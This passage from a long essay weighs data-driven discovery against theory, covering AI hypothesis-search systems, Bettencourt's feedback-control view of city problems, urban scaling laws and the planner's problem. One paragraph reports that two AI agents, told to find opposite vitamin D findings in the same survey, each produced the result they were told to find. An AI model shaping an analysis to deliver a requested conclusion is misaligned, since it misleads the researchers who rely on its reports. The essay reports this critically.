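Suppose the model answers yes to 2 of 10 questions before the analysis and 9 of 10 after it. The program adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the first 10 answers, so its first estimate is 3/12, or 25 percent. It then pools all 20 answers with the two imaginary ones, which gives 12/22, or about 55 percent. Because the estimate has crossed 50 percent, the result counts as a surprise. The program builds later hypotheses on the branches of the search that have produced surprises, while still trying some neglected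 ones.

On 21 data sets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each, this produced 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other ways of searching. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with advanced degrees in science or engineering to rate the results from four of the data sets, and the raters found 67 percent of them surprising. The figure was 11 percent when the program had asked the model whether each hypothesis was surprising.

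If the model is usually right about its subject, a result that contradicts it is more likely than usual to be a fluke. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contradict the model and only 100 of them are true. A test that detects 80 percent of true hypotheses but passes 5 percent of false ones will pass 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so 36 percent of those that pass will be false. If half the hypotheses had been true, only about 6 percent of those that passed would be false.

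More of the surprises went the other way, with the model predicting an effect that the data did not support. Those are useful to know about, but a single data set may be too small to show an effect. The program also tests each hypothesis on the data set for which it was proposed. Human checkers found that about 98 percent of a sample of its experiments were suitable and correctly carried out. This shows that the program ran the intended analyses, but not that the results would appear in new data.

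AutoDiscovery cannot work without prior beliefs, because a result is surprising only if it differs from what was expected. Those beliefs come from a language model trained on a large amount of human writing. Similarly, astronomers found the orbit of Uranus strange because Newton's theory had led them to expect a different one.

### What happens when the data contradict the literature

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites evidence that hypotheses based on both the literature and the data are more useful than those based on either alone. But a system that has read the literature may rely on it even when the data contradict it.

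Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, asked eight language models to predict what a biological data set would show, then gave them evidence that conflicted with the prediction. Some conflicts were in the original data. The researchers created others by changing a well-known result, for example by reversing the direction of a link between a gene and a trait.

Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis based on the evidence in 92.3 percent of these cases, while GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score in the test, never proposed one. GPT-6 Astra's response is partly defensible, because some of the results were false and a good biologist might also suspect an error. But it proposed no hypothesis even when the surprising result was genuine. Specialists who discard patterns that look absurd, as Kitchin recommends, also risk rejecting genuine findings. GPT-6 Astra did follow conflicting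 evidence in a separate set of tasks on nuclear decay, so this behavior may be limited to biology.

Across the whole test, the models earned full marks on 60.8 percent of tasks that involved checking data, 34.2 percent of those that involved verifying an analysis and 0.6 percent of those that involved proposing a hypothesis. Full marks is a harsh standard, though, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 72.8 out of 100 on the hypothesis tasks. Of the 94 hypotheses the models submitted, 46.8 percent received no credit for novelty, often a sign that a model had only restated the result, while 30.9 percent received at least two-thirds of the novelty credit. Nobody has tested any of the 94 in a laboratory.

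Instructions can bias a system as much as what it reads can. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two programs the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both programs had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, such as whom to include and what to adjust for, and each produced the result it was told to find.

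The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. For each extra 10 units of vitamin D, one program found that scores on a 27-point depression scale were 0.045 points lower. The other found them 0.005 points higher, with a margin of error from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first program's estimate. Both analyses are consistent with a very small link. But a reader who saw only one of them would misjudge how firm the evidence was, and a program can produce hundreds of such analyses in the time a person takes to do one. Fa and Culjak recommend using the same programs to try to refute each finding before anyone publishes it.

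### Who picks out the useful findings?

Genome-wide scans use a threshold to separate likely associations from noise, which works because geneticists know roughly how many tests they are running. Systems like Kosmos have nothing comparable for deciding whether a finding matters. Each Kosmos report contains three or four proposed discoveries, each based on about 25 claims. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and that experts need a lot of time to sort through its reports. Experts also prepare the data, and how they do so can change what Kosmos finds.

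Some later systems involve scientists earlier. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which scientists choose, refine or replace hypotheses between rounds of research. With their guidance, the system built a program to predict the effects of changes in proteins, and only one of 106 existing methods did better. Other programs in the system trace each claim back to the recorded work and repeat the analysis. Scientists who worked with these programs found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who checked by hand, so people may soon need much less time to establish whether a finding is correct.

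## When can a problem be solved without theory?

A dispatcher can shorten the wait for buses by noticing gaps in the service and filling them, without a new hypothesis about passengers. In 2014, Bettencourt argued that fast measurement lets people solve many hard problems this way, "essentially without theory". He cited Anderson's essay when he made this claim, but he also set conditions and named many problems that don't meet them.

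### A car that reacts in milliseconds

Bettencourt's starting example was a self-driving car built at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which led him to conclude that "sometimes you don't need to be very smart if you are fast enough." After hearing a lecture about the car by Richard Murray, the engineer whose team built it, Bettencourt asked whether it learned from experience. Murray said that it didn't, because the team had built in all its responses. Bettencourt objected that the hardest part of driving is coping with the stupid things other people do, so surely the car needed a model of human behaviour. Murray said it didn't, because people act unpredictably but take seconds to do it, while the car's electronics respond in milliseconds. The car can brake or swerve once a driver has started to do something foolish, without having predicted it.

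The car's actual record supports this less well than Bettencourt's story does. Bettencourt, who warns that he is writing from memory, says the car completed the 2005 Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, a US military research agency. *Alice*, the team's own account by Rasmussen, Stewart and colleagues, reports a critical failure after about 8 miles. Even finishing the race would not have tested the point about other drivers. DARPA describes its 2007 Urban Challenge as the first time driverless vehicles had dealt with human-driven traffic in an urban setting.

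Caltech entered the same car in 2007, and it failed to qualify. Burdick, duToit and colleagues report in *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that it passed two of the three qualifying tests but did poorly at merging. A car can merge badly for many reasons, including bad sensors, so this doesn't prove that it needed a model of drivers, but neither race showed that it could do without one.

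The team had also built a good deal of mechanics into the van. *DARPA Technical Paper* (Murray, Burdick and colleagues, 2005) describes a design in which lasers scanned the ground up to 75 times a second and the van kept correcting its distance from a planned path. But the team first used the van's known dynamics to calculate the commands each path would need, so the van had to correct only the remaining error. They also used a simplified model that treats a vehicle as a bicycle to rule out paths the van couldn't follow.

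Braking distance sets another limit. However fast its electronics are, a car travelling at 54 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 2 seconds and 16 metres to stop, so braking won't be enough if a child steps out 10 metres ahead. At 36 km/h the car would stop in about 7 metres. A driver who slows down near a school is making a simple prediction about what children do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published research on programs that predict where other road users will go next, which suggests that quick reactions are not enough. Such programs needn't contain a theory of why people move as they do.

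### Why speed can replace understanding

Murray's car relied on feedback control, which keeps a system near a target by repeatedly measuring and correcting its deviation. A thermostat does this when it switches on the heating in a cold room. In a later essay for the Social Science Research Council, Bettencourt gives three conditions for using the method on city services. There must be a clear target that is easy to measure, a way to measure it locally and continuously, and a simple action that improves it.

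Bus bunching meets all three conditions. When a bus runs late, more people are waiting at each stop, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind. The bus after it has fewer people to pick up and catches up. Dispatchers can time the gaps at each stop and send out another bus when a gap grows too long, without knowing why anyone is travelling.

Bettencourt gives no formula for how fast the corrections have to be, but a simplified calculation, which is not his, shows what is involved. Suppose a deviation grows at rate λ, so that after t seconds it is e^(λt) times as large. Every τ seconds, a controller cuts it to a fraction r of its current size. Over one full cycle, the deviation is multiplied by

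r × e^(λτ)

and it shrinks only if this number is below 1. If the deviation doubles every 2 seconds, λ is about 0.35. If each correction halves it, r is 0.5. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds then gets 0.52, so the deviation nearly halves with each cycle. One that acts every 3 seconds gets 1.41, and after a minute the deviation is about a thousand times its original size, although each correction is just as strong.

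A fast controller can also be crude. If it corrects every 0.1 seconds, it can bring a deviation down by removing only 5 percent of it each time. A controller that corrects every 3 seconds has to remove about 65 percent each time, and to do that reliably an engineer has to know much more about how the system responds. Bettencourt writes that models of the response can be very simple if measurement and reaction are fast enough. He adds in the SSRC essay that the system must stay close to its target.

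He uses the Moon landing to show what theory can add. He writes that Apollo 11 could just conceivably have reached the Moon by feedback alone, with the thrusters firing according to whether the spacecraft was getting closer at a safe speed. But this would have been extremely difficult, because a launch happens very fast and takes enormous energy. Engineers instead calculated the route from the laws of motion and gravity, and used feedback for details such as the final descent.

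Acting quickly does not help if the action makes the problem worse. Bettencourt counts the control of cholera among the greatest successes of urban policy, and mentions John Snow's investigations in London in the 1840s and 1850s. London already had a clear target, because officials published the number of deaths every week. But many of them believed that foul air caused the disease, and in the late 1840s they had cesspools and sewers flushed into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. Snow argued that contaminated water spread cholera. Until officials accepted that, they could not have learned from better weekly figures that they should stop the flushing.

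Feedback control therefore assumes that the action causes the measurement to move in the intended direction. Old records may not show whether it does. If a city usually sends out extra buses when waits are long, its records may show longer waits when more buses are running, and someone who trusted the correlation would take buses away. This makes Bettencourt's argument quite different from Anderson's "Correlation is enough". Anderson had petabytes of stored data in mind, whereas a thermostat needs one current temperature reading and a working heater.

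### Which city problems qualify?

In Bettencourt's sense, a simple problem has a clear, measurable target that people can correct faster than it goes wrong. A complex problem has a disputed target, or causes spread over long times or large areas. He sorted common urban problems roughly by how fast they develop, how far they extend and how easily anyone can measure success. These are some of his entries:

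| Problem | Time scale | Area | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses and subways, fire, crime | Minutes | Metres | Simple |
| Traffic | Minutes | Metres to kilometres | Simple |
| Rubbish collection, upkeep of roads and pipes | Days | Metres | Simple |
| Sanitation | Years | Citywide | Simple |
| Chronic diseases | Decades | Citywide | Simple |
| Employment | Years | Citywide | Complex |
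| Education, economic development | Decades | Citywide | Complex |
| Poverty | Decades | Neighbourhood | Complex |

How a problem is classified depends on which part of it someone has to deal with. A fire crew can put out a blaze without knowing why the district has so many fires. A housing department that wants fewer fires ten years from now has to think about old wiring, overcrowding and whether landlords can afford repairs. Bettencourt says in a note to the table that social and economic issues become part of every problem over longer times. He thought patrols might control crime much as dispatchers control buses. A later section covers what happened when cities acted on predictions of fire and crime.

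He was similarly cautious at a 2013 workshop on big data and cities that he helped to organise. The Santa Fe Institute, which hosted it, quotes him as saying that nobody yet knew what effects such solutions would have over longer periods. José Lobo, another organiser, gave the example of buildings that use sensors and automatic controls to save energy, where people often prefer to open a window or shut the blinds. A heating system could respond to the open window by producing more heat, which would keep the room at its target temperature but waste the energy that the system was supposed to save.

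Bettencourt names influenza as an exception. Contagious diseases spread through local contact and have a simple measure of success, which should make them manageable, but public health authorities have failed to keep up with influenza. Its symptoms resemble those of other illnesses, and it typically affects 20 to 30 percent of the population over large regions. If cases doubled every three days and officials received reliable counts a week late, cases would have grown fivefold before anyone acted. This fits well with his reasoning about speed, so influenza is an exception only to the idea that simple measures and local causes are enough to make a problem manageable.

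Reacting quickly also helps only when the thing being reacted to is slower. Bettencourt expects that once most cars drive themselves and react equally fast, they will create new instabilities. He compares this with stock markets, citing an estimate that algorithms may make over 80 percent of trades, sometimes in response to news that other algorithms have written. In the formula, λ would then go up. A swerve that takes a person a second might take an automatic car a few milliseconds, leaving the cars around it far less time to respond.

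### Why are slow problems hard?

Bettencourt's argument about speed seems wrong about which problems are difficult. If people only had to correct a problem faster than it developed, poverty should be easier to solve than traffic, because poverty builds up over decades and a city can survey incomes every year.

But the effects of a correction are slow too. A dispatcher who sends out an extra bus finds out within minutes whether waits have fallen, and might try this 20 times in a day. A city that changes how it teaches six-year-olds, hoping to raise their earnings as adults, has to wait about 20 years to find out and gets perhaps five attempts in a century. Meanwhile employers, families and the population all change, so nobody can be sure how much of the result came from the teaching. Causes may also run both ways. The SSRC essay gives the example of a city that may be rich because it has good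 infrastructure, or may have good infrastructure because it is rich. In terms of the formula, the city doesn't know r, and may not know whether it is below 1.

A theory can shorten the wait for feedback. If researchers had good reason to believe that reading well at eight leads to higher earnings later, the city could test reading after two years and adjust its teaching. That feedback would be only as reliable as the theory connecting reading to earnings.

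Bettencourt says that his conditions are relative to the controller's response time, so whether a problem is complex may depend partly on who is trying to control it. He hopes that technology will make once intractable problems manageable. Public housing gives him some support. He classes it as complex, but notes that Hong Kong and Singapore have done unusually well with it. He thinks the likely reasons are apartments that households can expand as they prosper, careful matching of homes to households, and close monitoring with prompt repairs. A landlord who responds quickly can probably keep small problems from growing. But in education the delay comes from the time children take to grow up, which sensors can't shorten.

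### Who chooses the target?

Faster measurement doesn't settle disagreements about goals either. The best-known account of this difficulty is *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973). Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked". They argued that when members of a society hold different values, there is no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy on a social problem can't simply be correct or false. One resident may want lower rents in a district, while another wants no new buildings. Daily data on rents and construction would show how far the city was from each goal, but not which goal to choose.

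Bettencourt uses Rittel and Webber's term "wicked problems" for the problems that feedback control can't handle. He also argues that planning a large city in detail would take an impossible amount of computation (see the next section). Rittel and Webber's objection would hold even with unlimited computing power, because a computer can't find the best plan until people agree on what makes one plan better than another.

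Their argument doesn't separate social problems from technical ones as sharply as it may seem to. A social problem can have a goal that almost everyone shares, such as fewer infant deaths, and people can dispute the goal of a technical one, such as running a bus service. A dispatcher can shorten the average wait by moving buses from quiet suburbs to the busy centre, but suburban passengers may then wait an hour. The average wait looks like a clear target only because someone has already decided that every passenger's minute counts equally.

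Choosing what to measure takes some understanding as well. Suppose a city aims for six buses an hour. If they come every 10 minutes, passengers who arrive at random wait 5 minutes on average. If they come in pairs every 20 minutes, the average wait is 10 minutes, but a controller that only counts buses will do nothing because there are still six an hour. *Adaptive Cities* (Gershenson, Santi and Ratti, 2016) describes a general rule, which the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety. A controller must be able to tell apart all the situations that need different actions and have a suitable action for each. In Pietsch's terms, deciding to measure the gaps between buses instead of counting them takes external theory, which concerns the choice of variables. The dispatcher still needs hardly any internal theory of how passengers behave.

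The number of situations soon becomes too large to list. Twenty junctions, each either clear or congested, have more than a million combinations. Gershenson and colleagues therefore recommend rules that let parts of a system adapt to local conditions, so that traffic lights, for example, respond to nearby vehicles. They concede that purely local control can do worse than control based on information from the whole system. They go too far in saying that a system with as much variety as the city's transport would always be optimal, since having enough different responses doesn't guarantee choosing the right one.

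Gershenson and colleagues also argue that cities need more feedback because their complexity makes them hard to predict. This is compatible with Bettencourt's view that complex problems are the ones feedback can't solve, because the two use "complex" differently. Gershenson and colleagues call a system complex if its parts interact so much that they are hard to separate. City traffic is complex in that sense, but keeping it moving is a simple problem in Bettencourt's.

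### Billiard balls and the price of wheat

An older classification looks only at how the parts of a system are connected. In *Science and Complexity*, Weaver (1948) wrote that before 1900 the physical sciences had mostly studied "problems of simplicity", with two variables or at most a few. An example is the path of one ball on a billiard table. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation becomes impractical. With millions on a huge table, the problem becomes easier again, because statistics can give the average number of balls that hit a stretch of rail each second. Weaver called this kind of problem disorganised complexity. The statistical method depends on the balls moving haphazardly, and it would fail if someone lined them up and sent them along parallel paths.

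Problems of disorganised complexity can also be solved without theory, even without feedback. A life insurer knows almost nothing about when a particular customer will die, but it can predict how many will. If each of 10,000 customers has a 1 percent chance of dying this year, the insurer should expect about 100 deaths, usually between 80 and 120. With a million customers, the total will usually be within 2 percent of 10,000. The insurer doesn't need to know why people die, as long as the risks stay the same and the deaths are largely independent of one another. An epidemic would break both assumptions.

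Organised complexity lies between these cases, where many factors affect one another in ways that averages can't capture. Weaver's examples are ageing, the behaviour of a labour union and the price of wheat. He thought science would have to learn to handle such problems within 50 years, and hoped that electronic computers and teams from several disciplines would help.

Many of Bettencourt's simple problems belong in this class too. Buses on a route affect one another, but a dispatcher can keep them apart without explaining everything that delays them. A government can try to hold the price of wheat steady by buying when it falls and selling when it rises. It has a clear target, daily measurements and a simple action. But if it sets the price too high, farmers will grow more and customers will buy less, and the government will have to keep buying until it runs out of money. This happened to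 the International Tin Council in 1985, when it could no longer pay for the tin it was buying to support the price. An organisation can correct the price every day without a theory of the market, but it may need one to choose a price it can sustain for years.

### When the routine becomes the long term

Town planners have traditionally worked on problems that change slowly. In *Smart cities, big data* (2012), Michael Batty recalls that fifty years earlier they thought mainly about new towns, major roads and large housing schemes, and paid little attention to the small daily movements that keep a city going. Sensors are now drawing attention to those movements, but short-term planning is not new. In *How Can Big Data Be Used in Urban Planning?* (2016), Batty points out that police forces, emergency services and refuse collectors have long planned their work systematically, which has always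 required frequent data.

In *Defining smart cities*, a chapter written in 2019, Batty distinguishes the high-frequency city from the low-frequency city. He thinks patterns in data may be enough to automate routine, high-frequency processes such as traffic control, but that low-frequency ones, such as housing markets and the location of businesses, still require the kind of theory planners used before. His research group had nearly a billion records from London's Oyster cards for three months of 2012. It could use them to study how people changed their journeys when a railway line failed, but not where people had come from before they reached the station or where they went afterwards. Batty rejects Anderson's claim outright, and found that pattern recognition had produced very few new ideas about cities in the decade since Anderson made it.

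Over a long enough time and a wide enough area, the routine "merges into the long term", as Batty wrote in 2012. Suppose a city dispatcher keeps waits short on a suburban bus route by adding a bus whenever the gaps grow. The reliable service attracts more people to the suburb, so the dispatcher adds more buses. After 15 years the suburb has twice as many residents and the road has no room for another bus. The dispatcher's data would have given little warning, because the average wait never rose above its target. To foresee the problem, the city would have needed an account of how transport affects where people choose to live.

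## Does a larger scale make theory necessary?

A dispatcher who closes gaps in a bus service can't foresee that good buses will fill up a suburb over 15 years. Bettencourt argues that a large city can't plan by recording everything, comparing every possible plan and choosing the best, however much data and computing power it has. He calls this the planner's problem, and divides it into knowing the city's present state and calculating what to do about it.

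### A gigabit a second

Bettencourt thinks a planner could know the state of a city. For Tokyo, with 35 million inhabitants, he imagines 100 million streams of data from people and places, at one byte a second each. That comes to 800 million bits a second, or roughly a gigabit, which ordinary networks can already carry.

Sensors would pick up much less of what people know and want. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this point in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them benefit from it without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without needing to know why.

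Bettencourt's title echoes Hayek's, and he agrees with Hayek that people know their own affairs best. This is hard to reconcile with his view that knowledge is not the main obstacle. A sensor can record that a shop has closed, but not what rent would have persuaded the owner to stay. This objection doesn't affect his argument about calculation, which assumes that the planner has complete information.

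### Counting the plans

Bettencourt treats a city as a network of N people. A plan specifies which pairs of people have a social link, and each plan has scores for things such as income, crime and health. The planner has to find the plan with the best scores.

N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If the city has K links, the number of plans is the number of ways to choose K of those pairs. Four people form 6 pairs, so with 3 links there are 20 plans. Ten people form 45 pairs, and with 15 links there are about 345 billion plans.

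For large numbers, a standard approximation for factorials gives

ln(number of plans) ≈ K × ln(number of pairs / K)

Urban theory and mobile-phone records suggest that K grows as N^(7/6), because people in larger cities have more contacts each. The number of pairs grows as N², so the ratio inside the logarithm grows as N^(5/6), and its logarithm is roughly proportional to ln N. Leaving out constants,

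number of plans ≈ e^(N^(7/6) × ln N)

For a million people, N^(7/6) is 10 million and ln N is about 13.8, so the exponent of e is about 1.4 × 10⁸. Bettencourt gives 1.4 × 10⁷, which is N × ln N, without the extra sixth in the exponent of N. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because even e raised to his smaller figure has about six million digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 83.

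### Skipping most of the plans

Nobody could list that many plans, but a planner may not have to. There are more than 10^5,000,000 ways to order a million names, yet a computer can alphabetise them with about 20 million comparisons. It needs so few because alphabetical order is consistent. If Adams comes before Baker and Baker before Clark, the computer doesn't have to compare Adams with Clark.

Bettencourt's own problem can be just as easy. Suppose each link adds a fixed amount to the city's income, whatever other links exist. The best plan for a million people with 10 million links is then the 10 million most valuable pairs. A computer can find them by going through the 500 billion pairs once, even though the number of possible plans is as large as before.

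Real links do affect one another. An introduction to an investor may not help a cook until she also meets someone with an empty shop. But a planner would have to check every plan only if these effects followed no pattern, as in the world the no-free-lunch theorem describes, where the scores of a million plans would not help predict the next plan's score.

Any method faster than exhaustive search has to exploit some pattern, and knowing the pattern is itself a kind of theory, if sometimes a very thin one. A planner could start from the existing city, change one link at a time and keep whatever improves the scores. This assumes only that small improvements tend to add up. It can get stuck at a plan that no single change would improve, even though a very different plan would be better. Bettencourt allows for such rules of thumb but says they can't guarantee the best plan. A mayor would probably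 accept a plan that simply improves on the current one. His proof therefore rules out finding the best plan by exhaustive search, but leaves open how good a plan a city can find in other ways.

The proof also assumes that the planner can work out the scores of any given plan. This requires a theory of how a network of friends and business contacts produces income, crime and illness. The planner needs that theory because they have to predict what a plan would do, and this is true at any scale, even in a hamlet of four people with only 20 plans to compare.

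### Chess and Go

In his SSRC essay, Bettencourt compares the mayor's task to chess and Go. Anyone can describe the position on the board, but there are far too many configurations to list and evaluate. A city resembles chess with millions of different pieces, and he writes that this intractability "brings theory back in".

Computers now play both games far better than any person, without listing all the configurations. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and then beat leading programs at both. It learned which positions looked promising and ignored nearly all the others. Nobody knows how either game would end under perfect play.

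AlphaZero's programmers gave it the complete rules but no advice on strategy, which makes it a good example for people who want to do without theory. Because it had the rules, it could work out exactly where any sequence of moves would lead, and it could lose a million games without harm. A mayor can't replay 15 years of a city's history even once. A program could simulate the city, but its programmers would first have to specify how people respond to new buses, rents and jobs, or estimate this from past behaviour and hope that people kept responding the same way.

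### Twelve million products

A planner who knows the structure of a problem may still find it too large to solve. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an example in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Some Soviet economists hoped to plan production by linear programming, which finds the best mix of outputs when inputs and outputs rise in proportion. The number of steps the best methods need to choose n quantities grows, at worst, roughly as n^3.5. That is far slower growth than in Bettencourt's count, but a thousand times as many quantities can still take about 30 billion times as long.

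The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes a computer that can plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the planner has to treat each product in each place as a separate quantity. With a thousand places, one plan would take about a thousand years. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time. Fixed costs make planning harder still. A flight, for example, costs nearly as much half empty as full, and no general method can quickly solve problems with such costs.

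A thousand years is the worst case for a problem of that size, and a real economy may be easier. A coat factory, for instance, uses only a few of the 12 million products, and a program might take advantage of this. But Shalizi doubts that an economy would ever divide into independent parts, since every industry competes for the same workers.

He agrees with Hayek that markets supply constant feedback about what sells, which planners lack. He also cites Rob Axtell's result that trade between pairs of people can come close to stable prices in a number of steps that grows only as n². Bettencourt makes a similar point about cities. People and firms solve the planner's problem in parallel by adapting to local conditions, though he accepts that the result may not be the best for the city as a whole. He adds that self-organisation is not enough, even in a city like Mumbai that has plenty of it.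 A city also needs roads, water and power on the right scale, and he thinks we can use a theory of cities to work out that scale.

### Where the exponents come from

Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, propose that certain properties of all cities change with size in a predictable way, on average. The usual formula is

Y = Y₀ × N^β

where Y is a total for the whole city, such as wages or length of road, and N is its population. If β is above 1, larger cities have more of Y per person. Depersin and Barthelemy (2017), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, cite earlier estimates of 1.27 for new patents and 1.16 for serious crime. Water consumption has an exponent of about 1, and the number of petrol stations has one below 1.

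In 2013, Bettencourt also derived the values he expected from a few assumptions. In a simplified form, the argument has three steps.

- People gain from meeting others, in proportion to the density N/A, where A is the city's area. They pay to travel across the city, in proportion to its width, √A. If the gains just cover the costs, A grows as N^(2/3).
- Each person needs a stretch of road about as long as the distance to the next person, √(A/N). For N people this adds up to √(A × N), which grows as N^(5/6).
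- People meet on this network, so the number of contacts grows as N × N/N^(5/6), or N^(7/6). Wages and other results of social contact should grow at the same rate.

Doubling the population should therefore raise wages per person by about 12 percent and reduce the amount of road per person by about 11 percent. Bettencourt also uses the exponent of 7/6 to count the links in a city, so his proof that planning is intractable already draws on this theory.

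Some of the evidence fits the theory well. In *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years* (2022), Burghardt and colleagues studied the infrastructure of 857 metropolitan areas from 1900 to 2015. When they defined cities as dense patches of settlement, the exponents stayed stable and could closely match the theory. In *Settlement scaling theory* (2019), Lobo, Bettencourt and colleagues argue that ancient settlements share such regularities with modern cities, as one would expect if the theory applies beyond the cases it was built from.

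But a matching exponent doesn't show that Bettencourt has the right mechanism. Santa Fe Institute's *Researchers reveal cloud geometry behind city scaling* describes a rival explanation that derives the exponents from how a city's roads and residents fill space.

### How much depends on size?

Bettencourt and the physicist Geoffrey West wrote that "size is the major determinant of most characteristics of a city". Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, tested this on the economic output of 366 US metropolitan areas. A power law with an exponent of 1.12 accounted for 96 percent of the variation in total output. But a city with ten times as many people will produce much more in total. If output per person had nothing to do with size, a proportional rule would still have accounted for 94 percent.

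The power law accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in output per person, which is a fairer test. It predicted a typical city's output per person to within about 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for guessing the same figure for every city. Other curves did about as well, including one that levels off in large cities.

Shalizi then added the shares of four specialist industries, such as finance and technical services, for the 133 cities with full data. After that, size made no detectable difference. But large cities may be more productive precisely because they attract such industries, so this result is weaker evidence against an effect of size than it seems. The 24 percent is a more serious problem for predicting a city's productivity from its population. It matters less for *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (2010), by Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, which uses the power law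 as a baseline and measures how far each city departs from it.

The results also depend on how researchers define a city's boundaries. Depersin and Barthelemy report that in France, manufacturing jobs grow faster than population if researchers count continuous built-up areas as cities, and more slowly if they count metropolitan areas. Bettencourt told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Luis Bettencourt on the universal properties of self organizing cities* (Carroll, 2026), that the definition of a city is controversial and that he prefers to include everyone who commutes in to interact with others. That definition suits a theory about social contact, but Burghardt and colleagues got their close match with one based on density.

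### One city over time

Bettencourt compares urban theory to the laws of motion behind the Moon landing, where engineers used the laws to set the general course and feedback to handle the details. Those laws could predict the path of one spacecraft, but the scaling exponents come from comparing many cities in the same year and may not describe what happens as one city grows.

Suppose a city of 1 million people covers 200 square kilometres, and another of 4 million covers 400. The larger city has four times the people on twice the land, so the exponent relating area to population across the two cities is 0.5. But if the smaller city grows to 4 million at its present density, it will cover 800 square kilometres.

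Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found much the same pattern in 19 real cities. Comparing the cities with one another gave exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 for area against population, but each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its own population, sometimes with one change of rate. The sample is small, and other studies have found different growth patterns. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*, report that built-up land grew by more than the comparison between cities predicted. *Universal Patterns in the Long-term Growth of Urban Infrastructure in U.S. Cities* (2024) reports growth exponents that vary dramatically with a city's size and location. None of these studies found one exponent that holds for every growing city.

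Traffic gives a similar result. Depersin and Barthelemy used records of the time that drivers in 101 US cities lost to congestion between 1982 and 2014. In the pooled data for all cities and years, total delay rose with the number of drivers as a power law with an exponent of 1.36, so doubling the drivers multiplied the hours lost by about 2.6. About 30 percent of the cities individually followed a power law, but their average exponent was 2.46, at which doubling the drivers multiplies the hours lost by 5.5. In another 40 percent, the relationship between drivers and delay changed abruptly, and in Albuquerque the delay per driver eventually fell as the number of drivers rose.

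Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, replied to such findings by working out how the two kinds of exponent are related. If growth rates are constant, then approximately

exponent over time = exponent across cities + η/γ

where γ is the growth rate of the city's population and η is the rate at which Y rises in all cities regardless of their size. Suppose wages rise by 3 percent a year everywhere and a city's population grows by 1 percent. Its exponent over time will be about 1.17 + 3, or 4.17, even if the theory is exactly right. With population growth of 0.1 percent, it will be about 31. Marshall (2020), in *'Rosetta stone' for urban scaling makes sense of how cities change*, quotes Bettencourt as saying that time and population size "need to be treated separately".

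This reply works well for wages but less well for land. Marquis and Barthelemy found an average wage exponent of 4 to 5 for US cities over time, against 1.13 in a comparison between cities, and general wage growth could easily explain the gap. For land, turning an exponent of 0.6 into 1 in city after city would require η to equal 0.4 times each city's population growth, but η is supposed to be the same for every city.

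Other tests give the theory partial support. Keuschnigg's *Scaling trajectories of cities* (2019) reports that Swedish wages rise disproportionately as a city grows, as the theory predicts. But a doubling of population goes with a 9.4 percent rise in the average wage within a city and only a 3.9 percent difference between cities, and the pattern is unreliable in areas with fewer than 75,000 people. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* (2020), by Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues, removed nationwide trends from Brazilian data. According to Marquis and Barthelemy, the exponents within and between cities then roughly agreed for economic output but not for the length of water networks.

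A planner who wants to forecast one city's wages therefore needs to know both the scaling exponent and η, which cannot be inferred from the exponent. Bettencourt (2020) later extended the theory to growth over time, which it treats as the accumulation of small, fluctuating differences between people's incomes and costs.

### Kitchin and the physicists

In 2014, Kitchin complained that physicists who look for laws of cities often wilfully ignore a couple of centuries of social science, citing Bettencourt's early work on scaling. He also said their analyses leave out culture, politics, policy and capital. In *Urban Science* (2017), he added that many newcomers to the field have little grounding in earlier attempts to model cities.

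The charge of ignorance doesn't fit Bettencourt well. His 2014 article builds on Hayek, Rittel and Webber, and the urban writer Jane Jacobs, and he has worked with archaeologists on ancient settlements. According to the National Academies' *Challenges and Opportunities for Cities* (2019), he told a workshop that urban theory brings together geography, economics, sociology and engineering.

Kitchin's criticism of what the equations omit is stronger. Every theory leaves things out, and Newton could ignore a planet's colour because it doesn't affect the orbit. But if population accounts for only a quarter of the variation in output per person, some of what scaling omits must matter a great deal. Bettencourt himself says the theory needs more work on inequality, differences between neighbourhoods and change over time.

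Kitchin expects urban science to be a valuable complement to other research on cities, not a replacement for it. He reports that Batty recommends trying to understand individual urban systems rather than searching for universal laws, because urban systems are too large, fluid and diverse. Under this approach, a city that wanted to know whether better buses would fill up a suburb would study how its own residents choose where to live.

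## How far ahead can a model fitted to past weather and climate see?

Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, whereas a forecast of a city's growth may take decades to check. Forecasters also have long, detailed records and good equations for how air moves, so they can compare forecasts made with theory and without it.

### Looking for a day like today

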